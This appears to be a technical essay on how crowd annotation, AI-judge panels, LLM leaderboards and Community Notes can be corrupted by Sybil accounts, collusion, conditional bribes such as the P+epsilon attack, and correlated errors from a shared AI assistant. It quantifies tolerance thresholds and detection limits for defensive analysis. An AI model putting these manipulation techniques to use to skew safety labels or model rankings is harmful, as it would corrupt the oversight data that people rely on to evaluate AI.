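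These counts are 11.3% and 7.3% of the 150 requests. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, comes close to that, so 11.3% is the safer figure for the effect of the filter.

The study measures inconsistency rather than attacks, and removing half the annotators is different from bribing them. But the flips still limit how large the honest margin can be. If most of the 50 consistent annotators call a request harmful, at least 26 of the full 100 do, so the full group can split no more unevenly than 74 to 26 on a request whose verdict flips. The honest-margin formula gives a threshold of 32% at that split and a lower one for any closer split.

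PluriHarms cannot show how common such requests are in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues looked for borderline cases. They used an AI model to write requests at 11 levels of harm and took 64% of the final set from the middle three.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset that did not select for borderline cases in this way. Three annotators labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On any of those posts, a single corrupt annotator could have changed the outcome, depending on which of the three was corrupt.

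Even if 80% of honest people favour one of two labels, three of them will disagree 48% of the time, so this disagreement does not mean half the posts were near-ties. The threshold in that case is 37.5%. Posts whose majority label was "offensive" were closer, with disagreement on 67.9% of them in the test set. Under the same two-label approximation, that implies about 65% of honest people favour one label, and the threshold is about 24%.

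The choice of categories affects these margins. Muhumuza and colleagues found that in 42.6% of the test posts with disagreement, annotators differed only over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A platform that merged those two labels would cut disagreement from about half of the test posts to under 30%, and an adversary would need more votes to reverse the affected verdicts. However, the platform could no longer distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones.

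Wording can also change how honest annotators vote. PluriHarms includes two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as equivalent. The requests received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. An adversary who can influence how a question is phrased may therefore be able to narrow the margin among honest annotators before bribing anyone.

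A consistency filter, like the quality filters described earlier, would do little to stop collusion, because a colluder who gives a rating of 0 to every request on one theme would appear perfectly consistent.

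## Estimating how much of the crowd one actor controls

A tolerance threshold is useful only alongside an estimate of the corrupted share. But a platform with 1,000 accounts can't tell from the accounts alone whether one person controls 5% or 60% of them. That person may have opened the accounts or may be paying their owners to give a particular answer. Annotators who have never met can have the same effect if they all copy the same AI assistant and its mistakes.

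### Why counting accounts does not count people

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), explained why it is hard to tell how many people are in a network of strangers. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, which store files or run calculations on several participants' computers in case some are faulty or hostile. The extra copies don't help if one participant owns all the computers. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

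A platform that knows its annotators only through their messages may receive the same messages from two people as from one person with two accounts. Douceur notes that two participants can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. He therefore considers tests that use up a limited resource, such as solving a computational puzzle against the clock, and proves four limits on them:

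- A participant with 50 times the resources of the poorest honest participant can pass the test 50 times and open 50 accounts.
- If the platform tests accounts at different times, a participant can reuse the same resources for each test and open any number of accounts.
- If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for them, ten colluding members can admit any number of false accounts.
- Vouching also fails if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, one participant can present a different name to each of 100 groups of ten and gain 100 accounts.

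Douceur concludes that if each corrupt participant has g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of corrupt identities tolerates only φ/g of corrupt participants. This is a cautious figure, because the extra accounts also enlarge the total. Under majority vote with unanimous honest annotators, colluders win when their accounts outnumber the honest ones, which happens when they make up more than 1/(g + 1) of the people:

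| Accounts per colluder | Tolerated share of people, Douceur's φ/g | Exact share for majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Without a trusted authority, a system can contain a Sybil attack only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of corrupt participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. An annotation company is better placed because it can check identities itself. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks. But certification works only if the authority gives each person exactly one identity, and according to the survey, Douceur offers no way to ensure this.

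A designer may also depend on an authority without realising it. Douceur's example is a storage system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relies on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed change to internet addressing would have removed much of the protection this gives, even if nobody altered the storage system. Similarly, a platform that allows one account per phone number relies on telephone companies to keep numbers scarce.

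### What each admission method assumes

| Method | Assumption | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | each person has one valid identity, and the checker can recognise forgeries | an adversary can pay real people |
| Cost per account | the adversary cannot afford many accounts, reuse one payment or recover the cost | a rich adversary can buy a majority |
| Invitation | corrupt members are too few to admit newcomers by themselves | colluders can admit one another |
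| Random recruitment | the list includes each person once, and colluders are no more likely than others to accept | an adversary can pay the people selected |

Charging for each account protects clear majorities better than narrow ones. Suppose a platform has 1,000 honest annotators and charges $5 per account. If the honest annotators are unanimous, an adversary needs 1,001 accounts to outvote them, which cost $5,005. If they split 550 to 450, the adversary needs only 101 accounts, which cost $505. The fee is also a weaker deterrent on a platform that pays for labels, because the adversary can earn back the fee for each false account.

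Random recruitment can fail when few people accept the invitation. If 1% of the people on the list are corrupt and all of them accept, but only 5% of the others do, the corrupted share of the resulting crowd is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

None of the four methods shows whether people judge independently once they have joined. Thirty bribed annotators with genuine passports and one account each would pass any identity check.

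### Shared mistakes as corruption without malice

Suppose a crowd of 100 annotators judges questions with two possible answers. Thirty colluders always give the wrong answer, 30 honest people copy the same AI assistant, and the other 40 judge for themselves and are always right. The right answer wins by 70 to 30 when the assistant is right, but loses by 60 to 40 when the assistant is wrong. Neither the colluders nor the assistant's users could make the wrong answer win on their own.

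If the assistant errs on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on all of those. If the 30 users instead stop copying and each errs independently 10% of the time, about three of them are wrong on a typical item, so the right answer wins by roughly 67 to 33 and almost never loses. The users' average accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the majority is wrong more often when they share an assistant because their mistakes all fall on the same items.

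The effective corrupted share is 30% on nine items in ten and 60% on the tenth. The average over the whole dataset is 33%, which looks safe and hides the problem. An auditor should therefore look for the items on which a shared tool is likely to fail and estimate the share there.

With three or more possible answers, the result depends on whether the colluders and the assistant give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the right answer still wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30. The colluders can prevent this by choosing the assistant's answer.

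Whether annotators who use the assistant count as corrupt depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If the labels are meant to measure a fact, these annotators are honest but sometimes wrong. If they are meant to measure the annotators' own preferences, these annotators' labels are unusable even when the assistant is right, because they record the assistant's choice.

### The effective number of independent judges

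Statisticians express the loss from shared error as an effective number of independent judges. Suppose the errors of n judges all have variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation r. The average of their scores then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 13 judges with r = 0.5, this gives 13/(1 + 12 × 0.5) = 13/7, or about 1.9. However many judges a platform adds, the effective number stays below 1/r:

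| Judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number measures how precise an average is. An adversary must still bribe seven of the 13 judges to get a majority, whatever the effective number is.

The calculation also shows why it helps to know which annotators share a tool. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators copy one assistant and the other 70 err independently, all with the same variance σ². The crowd's average then has variance (70 + 30²)σ²/100² = 0.097σ², about the same as the average of 10.3 independent judges. If the platform could identify the 30 and count them as a single judge, the average would be as precise as that of 71 independent judges.

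### Measured correlation between AI judges

Acharya and colleagues estimated how often their 13 AI judges failed together, using 1,000 answers each from HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback. For every answer, they measured the distance between each judge's scores and the reference scores. They recorded a 1 if the distance was within a chosen radius, and a 0 if it was larger or the judge's output was unreadable. They then calculated the correlation between these values for every pair of judges and averaged the correlations.

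Repeating this with radii that covered 50%, 70% and 90% of all the distances gave an average correlation between 0.47 and 0.53 on HelpSteer 2 and between 0.45 and 0.53 on UltraFeedback. Three judges this correlated are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The theory behind *ROPOLL* defines this correlation as the largest value for any pair, but Acharya and colleagues report the average, which may be lower. The measured correlation may also be too high, because a mistaken reference score can make all the judges appear to fail at once. UltraFeedback is especially vulnerable to this problem because its reference scores come from another AI model.

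Correlation makes it more likely that most judges fail on the same answer. If three judges each fail independently on 10% of answers, at least two fail together on 2.8% of answers. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, at least two fail together on between 5.5% and 14.5% of answers, depending on how often all three fail at once.

Correlation between judges also weakens the guarantee for the geometric median, which bounds the error only with some probability. Let a be the average failure rate and b a margin for chance variation, where a + b must stay below one half. With N independent judges, the chance that the bound fails is at most e^(−Nb²/2), which is 0.03% for 100 judges and b = 0.4. For correlated judges, Acharya and colleagues can prove only that the chance is at most 1/(b²m), where m is the effective number of independent judges. Since b is below 0.5, this limit is above 100%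 unless m exceeds 4. At a correlation of 0.5, m stays below 2 however many judges the panel has, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the probability bound is uninformative for their three-judge panels. They suggest it would be useful with 10 to 30 judges, a correlation of 0.2 and b = 0.2, but for those values their formula gives a bound of at least 570%. The geometric median may still work well on such panels, but there is no proof of how often it does.

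### How many crowd workers use AI

About a third of crowd workers have used AI to write answers, according to two estimates cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to write text. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used such models to answer open-ended questions.

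Both estimates concern written answers, and the rate could differ for annotators who only choose between two outputs. Self-reports may also miss people who do not want to admit using AI. But if 34 of 100 annotators relied on one assistant, an adversary would need only 17 colluders to form a majority on the items that the assistant got wrong.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, which is a share of researchers, not of workers. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Less experienced researchers may have missed some cases, but they may also have run fewer studies. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

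The researchers who noticed AI use relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast completion, and only five of the 44 used automated detection tools. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text. They cite Westwood (2025) for the finding that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks. A survey platform whose checks find no automated respondents may therefore still have some, but the finding doesn't show how common they are.

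Comparing a worker's labels with other people's may not reveal AI use either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people in the United States each labeled 20 texts, half of them easy for AI models to agree on and half difficult. AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker who secretly used AI might therefore look more reliable than one who did not.

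Unreliable annotators can be a majority even without AI or collusion. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what "they" refers to in a sentence, had to disregard 23 of 41 crowd workers (56%) because of inattention and poor-quality work. Discarding their answers raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The sample is small, and careless workers do much less damage than the same number of colluders would.

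### Coordinated votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI models by asking visitors to choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Several studies have measured how few votes it takes to change such a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated strategic voting on more than 100,000 public votes from LMArena, one of the best-known leaderboards. Manipulating under 2% of the votes could move many models up two or three places. Manipulating about 10% could move 42% of models up more than ten places, and some as many as 20.

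Other studies give smaller figures. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly 1,000 votes could alter a simulated version of the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, if it had no bot protection or other defences. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites Min and colleagues (2025), who found that a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million, about 0.02%, could significantly change the top of the ranking.

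The study's experiments removed votes instead of adding them, and removing 0.003% could change which model came first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that changing the top of the ranking required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena but 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%, on MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and 80 carefully constructed questions. The researchers chose which votes to remove after seeing all of them, so these figures mainly measure how close the leading models are.

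None of these experiments counted votes that somebody had actually coordinated. They help an auditor estimate a leaderboard's tolerance threshold, but the auditor needs other evidence to estimate the corrupted share.

### Estimating the share from imperfect detection

Software that looks for coordinated accounts can help estimate how much of the crowd one actor controls, but its mistakes affect the estimate. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) tests a method that looks for unusual distributions of ratings and then for accounts that repeatedly take part where they occur. Adding this evidence to a measure of which accounts act together raised ROC-AUC from 0.750 to 0.874 in tests with several kinds of manipulation. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulating account looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen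 clean one, so the combined method still gets about one in eight of these comparisons wrong.

The share of accounts that a detector flags is therefore not the corrupted share. Suppose 30 of 1,000 accounts belong to colluders, and a detector catches 80% of colluders but wrongly flags 10% of honest accounts. It flags 24 colluders and 97 honest annotators, or 12.1% of all accounts. An auditor who knows both error rates can recover the true share. If f is the flagged share, t the fraction of colluders the detector catches and w the fraction of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then

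c = (f − w)/(t − w) = (0.121 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 3%.

Small errors in these rates change the estimate considerably:

| Colluders caught (t) | Honest accounts wrongly flagged (w) | Estimated corrupted share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 10% | 7.0% |

The last row matters most in practice, because a detector that catches 80% of the colluders in a test may catch fewer colluders who behave differently from those in the test. If honest annotators split 53 to 47, the honest-margin formula gives a threshold of 5.7%. The verdict is therefore safe if the colluders' true share is 3% but can be reversed if it is 7%, and the detector flagged the same 121 accounts in both cases.

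## Weighting or paying annotators by agreement with one another

A platform that cannot identify colluders from their accounts may try to identify them from their answers. It can give more weight to annotators who usually agree with the others, remove those who rarely do, or pay for agreement. These methods can improve on a simple majority vote when most annotators are honest, but they favour corrupt annotators when those are the majority, because corrupt annotators can agree with one another at least as well as honest ones do.

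### The Dawid–Skene model

Many methods for weighting annotators start from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes it as a model in which each annotator has fixed error rates that may depend on the correct label. For example, an annotator might recognise 95% of safe chatbot responses but only 70% of unsafe ones. Given the correct label, annotators err independently of one another. In the simpler one-coin version, each annotator has one probability p of being right, which is the same for every item.

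A platform can estimate these accuracies without knowing any right answers, by counting how often annotators agree. With two possible answers, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

It helps to replace accuracy with skill, s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for an annotator who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula then becomes

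2a − 1 = s₁s₂.

Three annotators form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown skills. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Annotator 1 has skill 0.8 and accuracy 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

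The platform can then hold a weighted vote. If the model is correct, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.85 at 0.7 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the annotator's vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe".

### The mirror solution

The equation s₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, s₁ = −0.8, which makes annotator 1 right only 10% of the time. The other two accuracies then become 0.2 and 0.3, and every pair agrees exactly as often as before:

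| Pair | Agreement if accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | Agreement if accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% | 0.02 + 0.72 = 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% | 0.03 + 0.63 = 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% | 0.06 + 0.56 = 62% |

If half the items are safe and half unsafe, the two solutions also predict the same frequency for every combination of three answers, so, as in the exchange argument, collecting more labels cannot tell us which is correct. If the split is uneven, the mirror solution also reverses the shares, so 95% safe items become 5%. A designer who already knows that most items are safe can then reject the mirror solution, but that knowledge comes from outside the crowd.

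Without such information, we have to rely on an assumption. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) cites a proof that the one-coin model has a unique solution if annotators are better than guessing on average and at least three of them are not merely guessing.

A corrupt majority can exploit that assumption. Suppose 40 honest annotators are each right 80% of the time, and 60 corrupt ones answer the same way but reverse their answers, so each is right 20% of the time. The average accuracy is 44%, but it is 56% in the mirror solution, so the method selects that solution and gives the honest annotators negative weights.

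The result is worse than an ordinary majority vote in one respect, because it hides from an auditor that the vote was close. On a typical item, 56 of the 100 annotators give the wrong answer and 44 give the right one. After the method reverses the votes of the 40 honest annotators, the count is about 80 to 20 for the wrong answer.

### Collusion below one half

A minority of colluders can also distort the model's estimates, because the model assumes that annotators make errors independently. If three annotators always give identical answers, their agreement looks like perfect accuracy under that assumption.

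Suppose these three colluders toss one shared coin for each item, and seven honest annotators are each right 80% of the time. The one-coin model can explain the data in two ways. If the colluders are always right and the honest annotators are guessing, each observed set of ten answers has a probability of 1 in 256. If the honest annotators are 80% accurate and the colluders are guessing, the typical probability is about 1 in 480. The first explanation fits better, although it is wrong, and its advantage multiplies with every item. The correct explanation fits better only when there are at least 11 honest annotators of this accuracy against the three colluders.

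Software may still find the correct explanation. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators' accuracies. It stops at a solution that no small change improves, so if it starts from the majority vote, it may never reach the colluders' solution.

### Three methods designed for adversaries

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) bases each annotator's reputation on penalties. In the simpler of its two versions, the annotators on each side of a disputed item split one unit of penalty equally. If eight annotators say "safe" and two say "unsafe", the eight receive 1/8 each and the two receive 1/2 each. Annotators with high average penalties look like outliers, and the platform can remove them.

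In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten annotators in this way improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. But with the 60 corrupt annotators described above, the average penalty is about 0.022 for honest annotators and about 0.019 for corrupt ones, so the filter tends to remove honest annotators first.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that a small group can defeat both majority vote and EM if its members label everything. Suppose 1,000 honest annotators never make mistakes, but each item receives only five honest labels. If six adversaries mislabel every item, they make up 0.6% of the annotators but supply 55% of the labels on each item, and both methods return the wrong answer for every item.

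Their second version limits such damage by assigning each side's whole penalty to a single annotator and spreading these penalties as evenly as possible. Six people who dispute thousands of items then accumulate large penalties. Under any rule that ignores who the annotators are, k adversaries can still cause errors on at least about k/(2r) items in the worst case, where r is the number of honest labels per item. With 100 adversaries and five honest labels per item, that is at least about ten items.

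Kleindessner and Awasthi allow more corruption. They assume that at least n/2 + 2 of n annotators follow the one-coin model with accuracy above one half, and the rest may answer arbitrarily and collude perfectly. This permits 48 adversaries among 100 annotators, but only three among ten. Their method looks for a group of the required size whose errors are uncorrelated with everyone else's. They prove that only one set of accuracies can satisfy this condition, and that the estimates approach the true accuracies as annotators label more items in common. Halving the error bound takes 256 times as many shared items.

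Kleindessner and Awasthi show that if exactly half the annotators are reliable, two solutions can fit, each with a different half reliable. With 60 corrupt annotators who imitate honest ones, the true solution contains only 40 people with accuracy above one half, fewer than the required 52. The mirror solution, in which the reliable and unreliable groups are swapped, contains 60, so the method returns it.

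Many platforms cannot have every annotator label every item, so *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) works from a table of skill products with many missing entries. Its method repeatedly estimates each annotator's skill from the skills of people who labeled some of the same items, dropping the F highest and F lowest estimates each time, much like a trimmed mean. It recovers the honest annotators' skills if nobody shares items with more than F adversaries and the network of shared items is dense enough. Specifically, for any two separate groups of annotators, at least one group must include someone who shares items with at least 2F + 1 people outside it.

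On sparse random networks, the tolerable share of adversaries falls toward zero as the number of annotators n grows, but very slowly. It is about 1/(2 ln ln n), which is still 16% for 10 billion annotators. In experiments with artificial adversaries, the method had the lowest error on 16 of 17 real datasets, and on some large ones it tolerated corruption of around one half.

Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm first recovers the size of each annotator's skill, then finds its sign in a separate step. In the example with 60 corrupt annotators, every skill has size 0.6, and the first step recovers all of these sizes correctly. The answers don't determine the overall sign, so if the second step assumes an honest majority, it gives every skill the wrong sign.

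| Method | Assumption about honest annotators | What it proves | Result when 60 of 100 imitate honest annotators in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues | a majority | a limit on the number of items adversaries can affect | honest annotators get the worse reputations |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | at least n/2 + 2, independent and better than guessing | accuracies converge to the true ones | the mirror solution |
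| Ma and Olshevsky | at most F adversaries among anyone's partners | exact skills, given a dense enough network | correct sizes, reversed signs |

Traganitis and Giannakis point out that all three methods assume an honest majority. Their own method divides annotators into two groups by their patterns of agreement, and can in principle do so with only five honest annotators when there are two possible answers. To tell which group is honest, the designer must still either assume that most annotators are honest or already trust one of them.

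### Paying for agreement

A platform can also try to make annotators honest by paying them when their answers match other people's, which economists call peer prediction. Suppose a platform pays $1 to everyone who votes with the majority. Someone who expects the others to tell the truth should also tell the truth, because a lie would earn nothing. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. But lying is also an equilibrium, because someone who expects the others to lie earns the $1 only by telling the same lie.

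When annotators make mistakes, coordinated lying can even pay better. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, labels are balanced, and the platform pays $1 for matching one other annotator chosen at random:

| What everyone does | Average pay per item |
|---|---|
| reports honestly | $0.68 |
| reports the opposite of what they believe | $0.68 |
| always says "safe" | $1.00 |

The second row is the mirror solution applied to payments. The outcome in the third row can arise without a conspiracy, because annotators may all realise that "safe" is the easiest answer to agree on.

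Rare labels create a further problem. If only 5% of items are unsafe, an annotator who believes an item is unsafe should still expect an honest colleague to call it safe 70% of the time, so saying "safe" pays more. The platform can correct this by paying more for agreement on "unsafe". In this example, honest reporting becomes an equilibrium if a match on "unsafe" pays between 2.3 and 3.8 times as much as a match on "safe". But if it pays three times as much, annotators would earn the most by all calling everything unsafe.

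### The conditional bribe

A briber can exploit payment for agreement without spending anything. Buterin (2015) describes this scheme in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits it to Andrew Miller. Voters earn P for matching the majority. The briber promises P plus a small amount to each voter who gives the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Suppose the right verdict is "unsafe", P is $1 and the briber offers $1.01 for a losing vote for "safe":

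| | You vote "unsafe" | You vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "unsafe" | $1 from the platform | $1.01 from the briber |
| Most others vote "safe" | nothing | $1 from the platform |

Voting "safe" pays more in both rows, even for someone who is sure that the briber will fail. If everyone votes for the higher payment, "safe" wins, so the condition for the bribe is not met. The briber then owes nothing, and the platform pays the voters for the false verdict.

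Voters must believe, however, that the briber will pay if the false answer loses, which could cost up to 49 × $1.01, or about $49, with 100 voters. The briber must also be able to check how each person voted. Buterin suggests that a briber could rely on reputation, a trusted intermediary who holds the money, or a smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically on a blockchain. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presents a working contract that buys votes in an online poll, and *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents one for bribing the operators who validate Ethereum transactions.

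Deposits make the briber's promise harder to back. If each voter deposits $50 and loses it by voting with the minority, the briber has to offer more than $51 per losing vote and be able to pay about $2,500, though a successful attack would still cost the briber nothing.

Voters could profit at the briber's expense by arranging for 51% to vote truthfully and 49% to collect the bribe. Buterin notes that this plan is unstable because each of the 51% would earn more by switching. He acknowledges that Bitcoin-style mining has survived despite a similar weakness, perhaps because enough participants won't cooperate with an attacker. If 51 of 100 voters refuse to lie for a cent, the bribe fails and the briber has to pay.

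An auditor's estimate of the corrupted share can therefore be out of date within a day, since a crowd with no colluders could become majority-corrupt if somebody makes a credible offer.

### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

X's Community Notes uses a different kind of agreement. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which any sufficiently large group could arrange. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, describe the replacement, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

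rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is the rater's leniency, and the two f terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, both inferred by the software from past ratings. If the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their f terms is positive, so the model predicts a favourable rating. i(note) measures helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains. In the basic system, X publishes a note if this score exceeds about 0.40.

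The software chooses all these values to fit the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty is five times as heavy on the i terms as on the f terms, so the model prefers to explain support by viewpoint. A simplified calculation shows the effect. It uses the published penalties and μ = 0.17, and assumes that raters have average leniency and fixed viewpoints of 0.8 or −0.8:

| Ratings | Score of the note |
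|---|---|
| All raters are on one side and say "helpful" | 0.19 |
| Half are on each side, and only one side says "helpful" | 0.29 |
| Half are on each side, and all say "helpful" | 0.72 |

In this example, a one-sided group fails no matter how many members it has. The protection is weaker against moderates, since a one-sided group at 0.4 would give the note a score of 0.43. To guard against this, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

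Bridging, as designers call this approach, is not anonymous, because a rating's effect depends on the rater's history. Adversaries can choose their histories as well as their ratings, so a group with members on both sides, or with accounts that have imitated both, can supply the cross-party agreement that the rule rewards. The score also measures breadth of appeal, so a false claim that both sides like would score well.

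### Evidence from Community Notes

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations on real Community Notes data. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, if the colluders could have any viewpoint from −1 to 1. The simulated accounts reached only about −0.4 to 0.4, and for that range the figure is 7.0%. Coordinated ratings could not lift any of the notes that the system had already classed as unhelpful.

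They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose raters at −0.5 all like a note and one at −1 rates it "not helpful". The model then fits a steep rise in approval towards the other side, so it predicts even more approval at the centre. This violates positive responsiveness, one of May's four conditions for majority rule.

The simulations covered only the core formula and assumed that nobody else responded to the newly published note. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. As a result of the study, it now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X requested ratings from a sample of 1% of contributors, an adversary would need about 100 times as many accounts. Random assignment protects small panels in the same way.

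Suppressing good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters, some of whom marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published no helpful notes. A group that targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them, and it left other notes unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

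The system has a filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes. Truong and colleagues found that it worked well against small numbers of bad raters but stopped working when bad raters reached about 12%, because they had then shifted the outcomes enough to look accurate. Bad raters can therefore corrupt the standard they are judged by even when they are far fewer than half. The simulation used artificial raters and left out some of X's later safeguards, so the percentages are uncertain. Even with no bad raters, the simulated system failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes.

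Rewarding agreement may also change how honest people vote. In September 2022, the programme began tying the right to write notes to how often a contributor's ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

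Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but existing users shifted more than newcomers did, which fits their explanation. If they are right, the reward makes ratings less independent and makes the majority look larger than it is.

They propose weighting contributors by how predictable their ratings are, after allowing for each person's leniency and viewpoint. A consistent dissenter would keep their influence. In tests, the method predicted later ratings better than X's algorithm did. It may not stop collusion, though, because colluders who follow a script can be very predictable.

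## Getting a right answer when honest annotators are the minority

A platform can use patterns of agreement to divide a crowd into camps, but when honest annotators are the minority, it needs information from outside the crowd's answers to learn which camp is honest. A few trusted checks can provide that information. The reasons annotators give for their answers may also help if people or AI models can verify the steps of an argument.

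### A short list of candidate answers

When the honest share α is below one half, a rule may still be able to narrow down the possibilities without outside information. Charikar and colleagues study this as list-decodable learning, in which the rule returns a short list of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth.

The list can be short because only a few camps can be as large as the honest one. If honest annotators make up a share α of the crowd and agree with one another, their camp contains at least that share. Each annotator belongs to one camp, so at most 1/α camps can be that large. That limit is five camps if 20% of annotators are honest and 100 if 1% are. Corrupt annotators who split into smaller groups don't make the list, and those who join the honest camp have to give mostly honest answers.

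In practice, honest scores vary, so an adversary can place false scores close to them and shift the camp's average. If the honest scores have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues prove that the best candidate is within order σ/√α of the honest mean, ignoring logarithmic factors. σ/√α is about 2.2σ when 20% of the scores are honest and 10σ when 1% are, so even the best candidate may be a rough estimate.

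### How many checks it takes to choose from the list

Charikar and colleagues also define a semi-verified model, in which the designer has a large untrusted dataset and a small set of data points known to come from honest sources. They note that the number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates grows only logarithmically with m.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label the same 10,000 chatbot answers safe or unsafe. Only 200 are honest, and they make no mistakes, so their labels are identical. At most five camps of 200 or more annotators can each share identical labels, and up to four of those camps are false. An expert then labels 20 random answers. If a false camp is wrong on at least 20% of the answers, it matches the expert on any one check with probability at most 0.8, and on all 20 with probability at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15%. The chance that any of the four false camps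 passes all 20 checks is at most 4.6%. With 30 checks, it is at most 0.5%.

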